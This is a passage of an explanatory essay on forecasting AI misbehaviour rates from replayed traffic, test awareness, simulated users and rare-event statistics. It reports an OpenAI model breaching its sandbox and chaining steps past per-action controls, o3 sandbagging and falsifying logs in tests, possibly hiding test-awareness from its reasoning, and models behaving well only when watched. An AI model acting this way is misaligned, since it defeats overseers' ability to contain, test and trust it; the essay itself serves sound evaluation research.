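The weakness is plausible given what WildChat contains. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Few resemble a request to search twenty websites and build a spreadsheet from the results. The real traffic in this comparison came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer such tasks than Codex, so forecasts based on WildChat would probably be even less accurate for a coding agent.

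A rough ranking of models may not require very realistic conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it considered misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to probe for serious misbehaviour. The two rankings shared 11 models and put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order, although the researchers had to infer some model names in the Petri chart from release dates.

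One explanation for the agreement is that ordinary chats reveal a general tendency that also governs dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults such as poor instruction following, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about serious ones. They had no real traffic from the other companies, so they could only show that two proxies agree. They also worried that GPT-5.4, as the judge, might favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the test with o3 as the judge reversed only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias.

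### Traffic changes while a model is in use

Conversations can be unrepresentative even if they are recent and come from the right product. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates of misbehaviour during the deployments before GPT-5.4. For the typical category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. A change of model mattered more only among the categories with the largest variation.

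Some of that variation came from OpenAI, which adjusted the *system prompt* (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) and other settings while the models were in use. Chance also makes weekly rates vary when a behaviour is rare. A model's single "real rate" therefore depends partly on which weeks are measured. This affects the assumption of no change as much as the simulation, since last month's rate may be out of date before the new model arrives.

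The GPT-5.4 forecast used conversations from December 11 to January 31. The newest were about six weeks old when outcome measurement began in March, and the oldest were 15 weeks old when it ended. The team chose a long window to cover more kinds of request and even out seasonal effects, but now thinks the most recent conversations might have been better.

Weighting the old conversations can correct for a change in the mix of familiar requests, but it can't supply the requests nobody made before that a new tool, a connection to an outside service or a new product can lead to. Williams and colleagues warn that their results for similar models are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

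### When the old model would have given up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a jump. The company had built an internal model to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model did things that existing evaluations had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

The earlier tests had missed the model's persistence. In one internal evaluation, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but the public contest it was working on took submissions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The *sandbox*, a restricted environment meant to keep programs away from outside systems, blocked the submission. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its work publicly.

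The other was the combined effect of many actions. OpenAI's controls had mostly checked one action at a time, blocking some and requiring the user's approval for others. The new model could take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together got around a restriction. It was also worse at retaining its instructions over long runs, which a short test would not reveal.

These failures are hard to forecast from an older model's records. If the older model stopped when the sandbox blocked it, the record ends there. A new model that keeps trying for an hour makes calls for which the simulator has no recorded result and probably no similar example. The simulator has to predict how the sandbox would respond to an untried attack. If it always reports that the attempt failed, the forecast rate of escapes will be zero, whatever weaknesses the real sandbox has. Running the attempts in a copy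 of the sandbox would avoid this guesswork, but the copy would need the same weaknesses, and the model would have to stay contained when it found them.

OpenAI concluded that an evaluation should match both the mix and the length of real runs. It built new tests from the failures it had seen and says, without giving figures, that improving the model's results on them also made the model safer in use.

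OpenAI also replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved, this time with a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. The monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the earlier safeguards had, and OpenAI judged everything the monitor missed to be low-severity. The model did not necessarily repeat its original actions, partly because of chance and partly because OpenAI could not reconstruct the environments perfectly. OpenAI could replay these situations only because staff had already been using the model.

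## Do models and users behave in a test as they do in deployment?

A test with realistic requests and tools can still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour, because the model may recognise the test and behave differently. If the test covers a whole conversation, another language model often plays the user, and that model may be easier to deal with than a person.

### Three measures of evaluation awareness

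*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways.

- *Evaluation detection* is the ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 reads a finished conversation or coding run and labels it as one or the other. Needham and colleagues had used this kind of measure in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025).
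- *Stated awareness* occurs when the model writes in its chain of thought, without anyone asking, that it is in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).
- *Metagaming* is reasoning about how people will grade or monitor the work. A model that wonders whether hidden tests will run on its code is metagaming, even if it never considers whether the whole situation is a test.

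The traditional tests included scenarios that tempt a model to deceive, impossible coding tasks, SWE-bench and a mathematics exam.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation detection | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Stated awareness (alignment tests only) | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its false alarms among real conversations largely came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

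Replayed conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on all three measures. Traditional tests were off by a factor of about 18 for detection and 67 to 1,489 for stated awareness. However, GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, whereas in a forecast an older model wrote the earlier replies in each prefix. A new model might notice that those replies are not its own, and this comparison would not reveal it.

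### From recognising a test to acting on it

A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily think about it during the test, and a model that thinks about it doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of runs when it does not suspect a test and never misbehaves when it does. If it suspects a test in a share a of runs, then

measured rate = (1 − a)·m.

At the highest rate of stated awareness, 26.8%, the test would show about three quarters of the true rate. If every run with metagaming counted as suspicion, the group of tests with the most metagaming, at 76% of runs, would show only a quarter of the true rate. In the replays, metagaming occurred in at most 0.31% of runs, so they would show nearly all of it.

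This calculation assumes that whether a model suspects a test is unrelated to whether it is about to break a rule. The assumption matters because metagaming, even at its 0.12% rate in real conversations (120 per 100,000), is more common than most kinds of misbehaviour in the study. If a model became suspicious mainly when it was about to break a rule, a small difference in awareness between replay and deployment could still distort the misbehaviour rates.

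Some evidence suggests that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post by Schoen and Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment blog, discusses o3, which sometimes remarked in its reasoning that a scenario looked like a test of alignment. The post cites earlier experiments in which this awareness affected how often o3 misbehaved.

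They traced the remarks to a stage of training that rewards a model for solving hard problems. During that stage, stated awareness in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests.

A model that is more aware of being tested does not always look better. In one scenario, the model learns that a high score on a set of questions will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to answer badly on purpose. Between the end of that training stage and o3's release, metagaming in this scenario rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs, and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%.

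Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tested a version in which a low score blocks deployment. Reasoning about evaluation increased during training in the original version but not in this one. A model's awareness therefore depends on its incentives, and a low rate of awareness in everyday chats may not carry over to situations where more is at stake.

In another scenario, which pressures the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% by release and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to act honestly for the right reasons, or to leave metagaming out of its chain of thought. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to distinguish these explanations. If the second is correct, low rates of stated awareness and metagaming are weak evidence that a model is unaware of a test.

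A model can also behave differently in deployment than in a test if it behaves well only when it expects monitoring. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that works with sensitive data and concludes that nobody is likely to log its actions. The ChatGPT replays would probably miss such behaviour because they leave out temporary chats and business accounts.

### People in the customer's place

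Unlike a replay of a single reply, a test of a whole conversation needs someone, such as a simulated user, to respond to whatever the model does.

The benchmark τ-bench tests agents that handle customer service for an airline and an online shop. A language model plays the customer and follows written instructions, such as exchanging a keyboard for one with louder keys. The agent looks up orders and changes records, and it succeeds if the database ends in the expected state.

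In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks, and the agent succeeded in 63.6% of these conversations. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, succeeding in 77.8% of conversations with the easiest one.

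The difference may be larger with real customers. The researchers used a GPT-5 judge to remove conversations in which people played their role badly, which may also have removed some of the confusion real customers cause. The benchmark's rule for success is also a proxy. People judged 70.6% of the conversations it scored as failures to be successful, and a third of those it scored as successes to be failures or only partly successful.

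Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, studied how the difference varies between groups of people. They used GPT-4o as the agent and first ran each of τ-bench's shopping tasks five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each success level from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5, which set the average success rate with simulated customers at 50%. About 40 people from each group attempted four tasks each.

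They measured *calibration error*, which compares success with people (h) and with simulated users (s) at each level of difficulty i. The weight w is the share of human conversations at that level:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ · |hᵢ − sᵢ|.

| Group | Success with people | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
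| India, ages 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria, ages 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya, ages 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |

For speakers of Standard American English, the overall rate almost exactly matches the simulated 50%, even though the typical error at a given difficulty is nearly 12 points. Errors at different difficulties cancel out, as Judge B's did in the first section.

Across all US participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks in which it had always failed with simulated customers. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "0%" tasks were probably possible with simulated customers too. Chance is less likely to explain the gap for tasks with 60% simulated success, where the rate with people was only 39.0%.

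The difference in the agent's success rate between speakers of Standard American English and speakers of African American Vernacular English was statistically significant and grew with age. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. The differences between countries were not significant.

Simulated users can also mislead developers about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users, but for only 24.5% of those with people. Most failures with people happened because the user misunderstood something or only partly followed instructions.

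### Plausible messages, unrealistic conversations

Simulated messages can look realistic individually even if some kinds occur too often or too rarely. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of the messages GPT-4o simulated. A single longer message is therefore weak evidence of a simulator, since 71% of people's messages are longer too. But in a random sample of 20 messages, the chance that none has three words or fewer is 82% for GPT-4o and 0.1% for people.

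Averages can hide differences between simulated and real users. In Seshadri and colleagues' experiment, the two groups wrote messages of about the same average length, but simulated users used polite phrases in 39.2% of their messages and real users in 19.9%.

These habits make an agent's work easier. In one task in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The human customer typed only a name and postcode, the first attempt to find the account failed, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, needed three turns. It gave its details in full sentences, explained that it had no order number, and later confirmed the item, the order and the payment method in one message. When the agent made a mistake, simulated users also tended to suggest another approach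 politely, while people complained or repeated themselves.

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) attribute this to these models being trained as assistants rather than users. More capable models are not reliably better at playing users.

Realistic messages also don't guarantee realistic results. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' main comparison, GPT-4o's style was among the least human, scoring 31.5 out of 100, but its calibration error was 9.6 points, close to the 8.1 points between separate groups of people. GPT-5.1 reacted to errors more like a person than any other model in that comparison did, but its calibration error was 17.2 points.

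### Attempts to fix simulated users

The simplest fix is to tell the simulator what it does wrong. Zhou, Sun and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

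When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to use fewer polite phrases, with no other change, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator a typical name and a city from the participant's country reduced the error by 7.9 points for India and increased it by 8.6 for Kenya. Some of these changes may be noise, because five runs per task give only a rough estimate of difficulty, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level when the researchers reran them with the less polite simulator.

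Training models to play users has had mixed results. The four specialised models in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' comparison were no closer to people overall than the general-purpose ones, and agents succeeded less often with them than with people. The researchers attributed this to difficulty in following complicated instructions. The later simulator in *MIMESIS* (2026) did better, with a calibration error of 6.9 points on τ-bench, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, in the same role.

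Making simulated users more realistic does not necessarily improve calibration. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) compared ways of making simulated users resemble particular people on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. With Llama as the simulator, the baseline that used none of these methods came closest to the human success rate of 61%.

### Whether simulated users rank agents correctly

If simulated users made every agent's work easier by the same amount, developers could still use them to choose between agents. The two τ-bench studies with people cannot test this because each paired people with only one agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, but only with simulated users.

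Dou and colleagues had 107 people hold 909 conversations with nine assistants, either to solve a mathematics problem or to write a document. They also had simulated users talk to the same assistants and had GPT-4o rate the conversations. For each task, they compared GPT-4o's ratings with people's across 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type.

With a basic simulator, the rank correlation was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. Giving the simulator a profile of each user, with traits such as message length and feedback style, raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. When GPT-4o rated the original conversations with human users, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.89. Most of the remaining disagreement in mathematics therefore came from the rater, while the simulated users still accounted for a good deal of the disagreement in documents.

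These correlations overstate how well the method would choose between two good assistants. In document writing, people rated all the assistants similarly except the weak Phi-3 models, so much of the ranking consists of separating those models from the rest. The profiles may also contain clues to the ratings, because GPT-4o extracted them from the rated conversations. If a bad assistant annoyed someone, the profile could describe that person as critical, and the simulator would then be critical whatever the assistant did.

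Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, deliberately created this fault and nine others to test whether existing checks on simulators would catch them. Three sets of checks each caught five or six of the ten. None of the three detected when a simulated user favoured one agent, although this changed the agents' scores and ranks. The checks' combined scores were even higher for simulated users who approved broken work.

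Together, the team's own checks detected all ten, but their comparison of overall behaviour missed simulated users who quit too early. The normal simulator produced longer conversations than real users did, so cutting them short made their average length more realistic. Only a check on whether each simulated user kept to the original person's requirements detected the fault.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six user simulators on 351 real work sessions. The simulator from *SimulatorArena* best reproduced the ranking of agents, but another was closest to real users, both overall and in individual sessions. The reference ranking came from real users' reactions, but the same judge model classified both the real and simulated reactions, so errors common to both could make the rankings agree.

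Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking of agents holds. If that set is a random sample, prediction-powered inference can also correct each agent's success rate, using the simulated result where it would otherwise use the judge's verdict.

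## How rare a failure can a matched rate reveal?

Replayed conversations and simulated users can reveal only the failures that occur in the sample. A forecast may match the real rate of every common failure but miss failures that are too rare to appear in the sample and will still happen in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

### When the sample contains no failures

If a failure occurs in a share p of replies, the chance that N independent replies contain none is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−Np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when Np = ln 20, or about 3. So if N replies contain no failure, rates up to about 3/N remain plausible at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

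After 100,000 conversations without a failure, the real rate could still be as high as 3 per 100,000. For a product that gives a billion replies a day, that would be 30,000 failures a day. This limit holds only if the judge recognises every failure. If it recognises only half of them, the limit doubles to 6 per 100,000.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has a 1 − e^(−0.1) chance, or about 10%, of including at least one such failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes 30 million conversations, 23 times as many as the team analysed in the study. Estimating the rate to within about 20% would take roughly a billion, in which the failure would be expected about 100 times.

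### The threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour

Williams and colleagues also preregistered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic above a certain rate. They derived that rate by assuming that the audit of about 700,000 real conversations would catch anything that appeared at least 10 times. They allowed for up to 10 new kinds and accepted a 5% chance that at least one kind above that rate would appear fewer than 10 times, which leaves a 0.5% chance for each kind.

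A count that averages 20 falls below 10 in about 0.5% of samples, so the threshold is 20/700,000, or about 0.0029%. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.0004% for the same sample, but it applies only if the audit can detect a single case.

The audit found no new behaviours, but the threshold depends on how many occurrences the audit needs to detect one. If it needed 100, the same calculation would give a threshold of about 18 per 100,000, which is higher than the rate at which GPT-5.4 helped with violent wrongdoing. The threshold applies to traffic after release. A pre-release replay of 200,000 conversations would have a threshold of 10 per 100,000, even with a perfect audit.

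### Why common failures say little about rare ones

Most of the expected harm can come from failures that no sample contains. If each fabricated fact does one unit of damage, GPT-5.4's real rate produces 322 units per 100,000 replies. A failure that occurs once in 10 million replies but does 100,000 units of damage adds another 1,000 on average. A forecast that matched every measured rate would miss about three quarters of the expected harm.

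Extending the pattern of the common cases does not solve this, because a curve can fit most of the data and be badly wrong at the far end. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared a curve of this kind with one fitted only to the most dangerous queries. They worked with each query's *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that the model shows a given behaviour when it answers that query once. Repeating the query many times gives an estimate of this probability.

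They turned each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

log(share of queries that score above ψ) ≈ a·ψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in a test set and extended the line. In a set of 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores cover the range from the top 1% to the top 0.1%. The extended line gives an estimate for the top 0.001%, roughly the worst query in 100,000. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

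A version of Claude wrote the queries, which asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The table gives each method's average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
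| Chance of at least one harmful reply, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The bell curve used far more data, but most of it came from queries that almost never cause trouble. Its forecasts for the share of dangerous queries were wrong by a factor of 2,000 or more on average. It also underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

The line is better but still rough. Its forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by much more. These tests also measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which is quick to compute, rather than the probability of any useful answer. In a smaller test, the team sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word. The average error for the worst query was a factor of 1.5 in that test, but the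 probabilities were also much larger.

The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that the test set already includes part of the tail. Suppose one request in a million contains an odd phrase that switches off the model's refusals. A test set of 1,000 queries will almost certainly not include such a request, so its ten highest scores will not reflect the problem. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and a real deployment may require forecasts over a wider range.

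### Testing risky requests more often

Instead of extrapolating, an evaluator can include more of the requests that are likely to cause failures and then correct for having done so. This is *importance sampling*. If request x makes up a share p(x) of real traffic and a share q(x) of the test, the estimate from k test requests is

estimated rate = (1/k) · Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ),

where h is 1 if the model fails and 0 otherwise.

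Suppose one request in 10,000 is about explosives, and the model gives a dangerous answer to one in 1,000 of these. The overall rate is one in 10 million. An evaluator runs 100,000 requests and makes half of them about explosives, which should produce about 50 failures. Explosives requests are 5,000 times as common in the test as in real traffic, so each failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimate is 50 / 5,000 / 100,000, or one in 10 million. Without the oversampling, the test would probably have contained no failures.

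The estimate is unreliable when the model fails where nobody expected it to. Suppose the model also gives a dangerous answer to one in 5 million of all other requests, which triples the true rate. The other 50,000 test requests have only a 1% chance of including such a failure. The estimate is still right on average, but about 99% of tests will put it near one in 10 million, a third of the true rate. The remaining 1% will put it at about one in 50,000, which is far too high.

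In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested importance sampling against measured rates. They ran more than 4 billion random inputs through a small language model to measure how often it chose particular next tokens (words or pieces of words). These rates lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then used each method to estimate the rates with about 65,000 runs of the model.

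Two versions of importance sampling, which search for inputs that make the token more likely, did best. The method that came third splits each of the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turns 65,000 samples into 4 billion artificial ones. Wu and Hilton are still interested in such methods because they don't need to find an input that triggers the failure. For some models, finding one is hopeless even though the probability is easy to estimate.

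Wu and Hilton's error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which are unknown in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reused the benchmark with a measure that allows zeros. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and estimated zero. The activation method overestimated these tokens because uncorrelated parts of an activation can still depend on each other. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which also uses activations but moves towards the rare event in steps, was less biased, though its errors varied more from token to token.

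The best activation method depended on how much each kind of error counted. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. The method that overestimates did better when underestimates counted much more, so someone auditing for catastrophes might reasonably choose it.

### Rare replies to the same request

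A failure can also be rare because the model seldom gives a bad reply to a common request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When each model gave only its most likely reply, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

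To avoid sampling 10,000 replies, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations. They sampled replies from the unsafe version and weighted each one by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it than the unsafe one. The results generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

That comparison leaves out requests for which 10,000 ordinary replies contained no harm, so it provides little evidence about probabilities much below one in 10,000, although the team's estimates go as low as 5 in a trillion. The method also requires access to the model's weights, a judge that recognises harm, and an unsafe version that produces the same kinds of harm as the original. If the original fails in a way that the unsafe version rarely does, the estimate will usually be too low.

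Small changes in wording could greatly change the probability of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama's estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from 1.3 in 10 million with the original wording to 28% with the rewrite most likely to elicit one. An accurate probability for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what happens when many people ask the same thing in different words.

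The team then used 30% of the rewrites to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But they describe splitting the rewrites at random, so nearly every original request would have had versions in both parts. Forecasting the worst case among requests on new subjects would be harder.

### Reaching a rare failure in steps

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The method needs only a model's replies, so it also works on commercial systems. One test estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes more than 20,000 tokens in response to a short prompt.

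They began with 1,000 random prompts and found that a tenth of the replies exceeded 878 tokens. They then made small changes to those prompts to produce a new set whose replies were all at least that long. A tenth of the new set exceeded 1,719 tokens, and a tenth of the next set exceeded 8,118. In the last set, about a third passed 20,000. Multiplying the shares (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335) gives an estimate that about 3 in 10,000 replies to random prompts pass 20,000 tokens, and it took only 3,700 replies to produce.

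In four cases where direct sampling was feasible, the average of five runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities. The method also needs milder versions of the failure that lead towards the severe one. The search can progress from long replies to longer ones, but it has no intermediate steps to use if a model misbehaves only when given one exact password.

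These figures are not deployment rates, because the prompts are strings of 40 tokens that the researchers generated from another model's vocabulary, and few users would type anything like them. Some estimates changed by up to two orders of magnitude when a different model supplied the vocabulary. For NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B, the share of overlong replies was 54.5% with one model's vocabulary and 0.9% with another's.

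### What adversarial testing adds

Adversarial testing, or *red-teaming*, is a search by people or programs for inputs that make a model fail. A successful search proves that a failure is possible and produces an example that developers can study and train against. It does not measure how often the failure occurs, because the searcher chose the inputs to cause it. Jones and colleagues point out that a search may find failures too rare to matter, or miss important ones by trying the wrong inputs.

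Wu and Hilton show that a red-teaming method becomes a form of importance sampling if the evaluator can calculate how much more often it produces each input than real traffic does. Nobody can calculate this for human testers who invent new attacks.

Predicting failures from a past rate also assumes that users send requests without regard to what works. An attacker who tries 25 wordings will reuse the one that succeeds and may publish it. A prompt that made up one in 10 million requests last month can then become common, with no sign of this in last month's traffic. A search for such prompts might find it before it spreads.

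Williams and colleagues propose oversampling risky conversations in future simulations, but they note that this won't help with new abilities that weren't used in the old conversations. Developers then have to write tests for situations that no user has yet created.

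## Does a model with the right statistics respond correctly to a change?

To test a situation that has not occurred yet, a proxy must respond correctly to a change. Matching past statistics does not ensure this, because two systems can have the same long-run distribution and still respond differently to the same change.

### One distribution, two responses

Suppose x is a room's temperature in degrees above its usual level. Draughts disturb it at random, a thermostat pulls it back, and a heater can add a constant push. A simple equation for this is

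dx = (f − γx)dt + σdW,

where f is the push, γ the strength of the pull, dW a random disturbance with mean zero and σ the size of the disturbances. In the long run, x follows a bell curve with mean f/γ and variance σ²/(2γ).

| | Calm room (γ = 1, σ² = 2) | Draughty room (γ = 2, σ² = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean with heater off (f = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 |
| Mean with heater on (f = 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
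| Correlation between readings one unit of time apart | 0.37 | 0.14 |

With the heater off, the two rooms have identical distributions because the draughty room's stronger thermostat offsets its stronger disturbances. The draughty room therefore has perfect distributional fidelity as a proxy for the calm room, but it underestimates the heater's effect by half.

The order of the readings distinguishes the two rooms, though a shuffled list would not. The correlation between two readings a time τ apart is e^(−γτ), and γ is twice as large in the draughty room, so a warm spell fades twice as fast there.

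The same function predicts what the heater will do. If someone turns it on at time zero, the mean temperature at time t is

f · ∫₀ᵗ e^(−γs) ds = (f/γ)(1 − e^(−γt)).

An observer can therefore work out the heater's effect from correlations measured while it was off. This is a simple case of the *fluctuation-dissipation theorem*, which connects a system's response to a small push with its fluctuations when undisturbed.

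### Turbulence models that match at equilibrium

Majda and Qi study the same problem in models of turbulence in *Strategies for Reduced-Order Models for Predicting the Statistical Responses and Uncertainty Quantification* (2018). In their terms, a model has equilibrium fidelity if it matches the long-run statistics of the undisturbed system. They describe this as necessary but not sufficient for predicting how the system responds to a change.

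They need the right starting statistics because they want to forecast the new statistics, and a forecast that starts from the wrong mean will usually end at the wrong mean. The starting statistics matter less when only the size of the change counts. For example, Judge A in the first section gave the wrong failure rate but still showed nine tenths of the improvement.

Majda and Qi use three chaotic models, TBH, K-Z and IL-96, to show that equilibrium fidelity is not sufficient. The models have 40 variables each and very different dynamics, but they share the same Gaussian equilibrium.

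IL-96 comes from a model that Lorenz devised in 1996, in which variables arranged in a circle imitate weather waves. Without friction or outside forcing, its equations are

du_j/dt = (u_{j+1} − u_{j−2}) · u_{j−1}.

These equations move energy between variables without changing the total, which is half the sum of the variables' squares. They also preserve volume in the space of possible states. A Gaussian distribution over states that depends only on the total energy therefore stays the same as the system evolves.

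TBH keeps a limited number of waves from the Burgers equation, a one-dimensional relative of the equations of fluid flow. *Quantifying predictability in a model with statistical features of the atmosphere* (Kleeman, Majda and Timofeyev, 2002) describes TBH's large-scale waves as changing slowly and its small-scale waves as changing fast, much as in the real atmosphere. K-Z, named after Kruskal and Zabusky, puts a similar wave equation on a grid of points. No statistic computed from any number of separate snapshots could distinguish the three models.

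Equilibrium fidelity also depends on which quantities one compares. Majda and Qi describe reduced models of the 1996 system, with friction and forcing included, that have the correct mean and variance at every grid point. These models still make large errors in how the variance divides between long and short waves. Majda and Qi call this an information barrier, because better tuning of the same quantities cannot remove these errors. *Model Error, Information Barriers, State Estimation and Prediction in Complex Multiscale Systems* (Majda and Chen, 2018) uses a similar framework to measure fidelity, sensitivity and information barriers.

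### Calibrating the response as well as the equilibrium

A full simulation of turbulence takes too much computation to repeat for every possible change, so Majda and Qi keep only the waves that carry the most energy. But these waves exchange energy with the ones left out. In the exact equations, the variances depend on averages of products of three variables, those averages depend on averages of products of four, and so on without end.

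The first stage, model selection, consists of choosing which waves to keep and replacing the three-variable terms with extra damping, which removes energy, and extra noise, which adds it.

In the second stage, calibration, they first require the correct mean and variances at equilibrium. As in the two rooms, this fixes only the balance between damping and noise, since doubling both γ and σ² leaves the variance unchanged. They set the remaining parameter by matching the response to a small kick. To measure it, they take many copies of the system at equilibrium, shift them all by a tenth of the mean, and record how the mean and variance return to normal. After such a kick, the shift would fade as e^(−t) in the calm room and e^(−2t) in the draughty one, just as the correlations do.

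In the third stage, prediction, they leave the parameters alone and apply new kinds of forcing.

To compare the true response with the model's, they use *relative entropy*. For a true distribution p and a model's distribution q, this is

P(p, q) = ∫ p(x) · log[p(x)/q(x)] dx.

It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. If both are bell curves, with true mean m and variance v and model mean m′ and variance v′, it becomes

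P = (m − m′)²/(2v′) + ½[v/v′ − 1 − log(v/v′)].

The first part measures the error in the mean relative to the model's own spread, and the second measures the error in the spread. If we use the draughty room as the model of the calm one, P is 0 with the heater off and 0.125 with it on. The measure penalizes models more for being too certain than for being too uncertain. A model with a quarter of the true variance scores 0.81, and one with four times the true variance scores 0.32.

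Majda and Qi tried two versions of their damping and noise on a system of three interacting variables, using 10,000 simulated copies of the system as the truth. One version keeps damping and noise constant. The other adjusts them to the total variance, so that if the total variance doubles, the damping rises by a factor of 1.4 and the noise variance by a factor of 2.8. At equilibrium the total variance has its usual value and the adjustment has no effect, so both versions have the correct mean and variances.

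They then applied a push that rose and fell periodically. In the hardest case, where energy flowed strongly in both directions between the variables, the constant version predicted two of the three variables badly, and no choice of parameters made its response accurate in calibration. The adjusted version followed the changes in mean and variance well. In an easier case, where the three variables had equal energy at equilibrium, both versions predicted the means accurately and hardly differed, so a test on that case alone would not have exposed the constant version's weakness.

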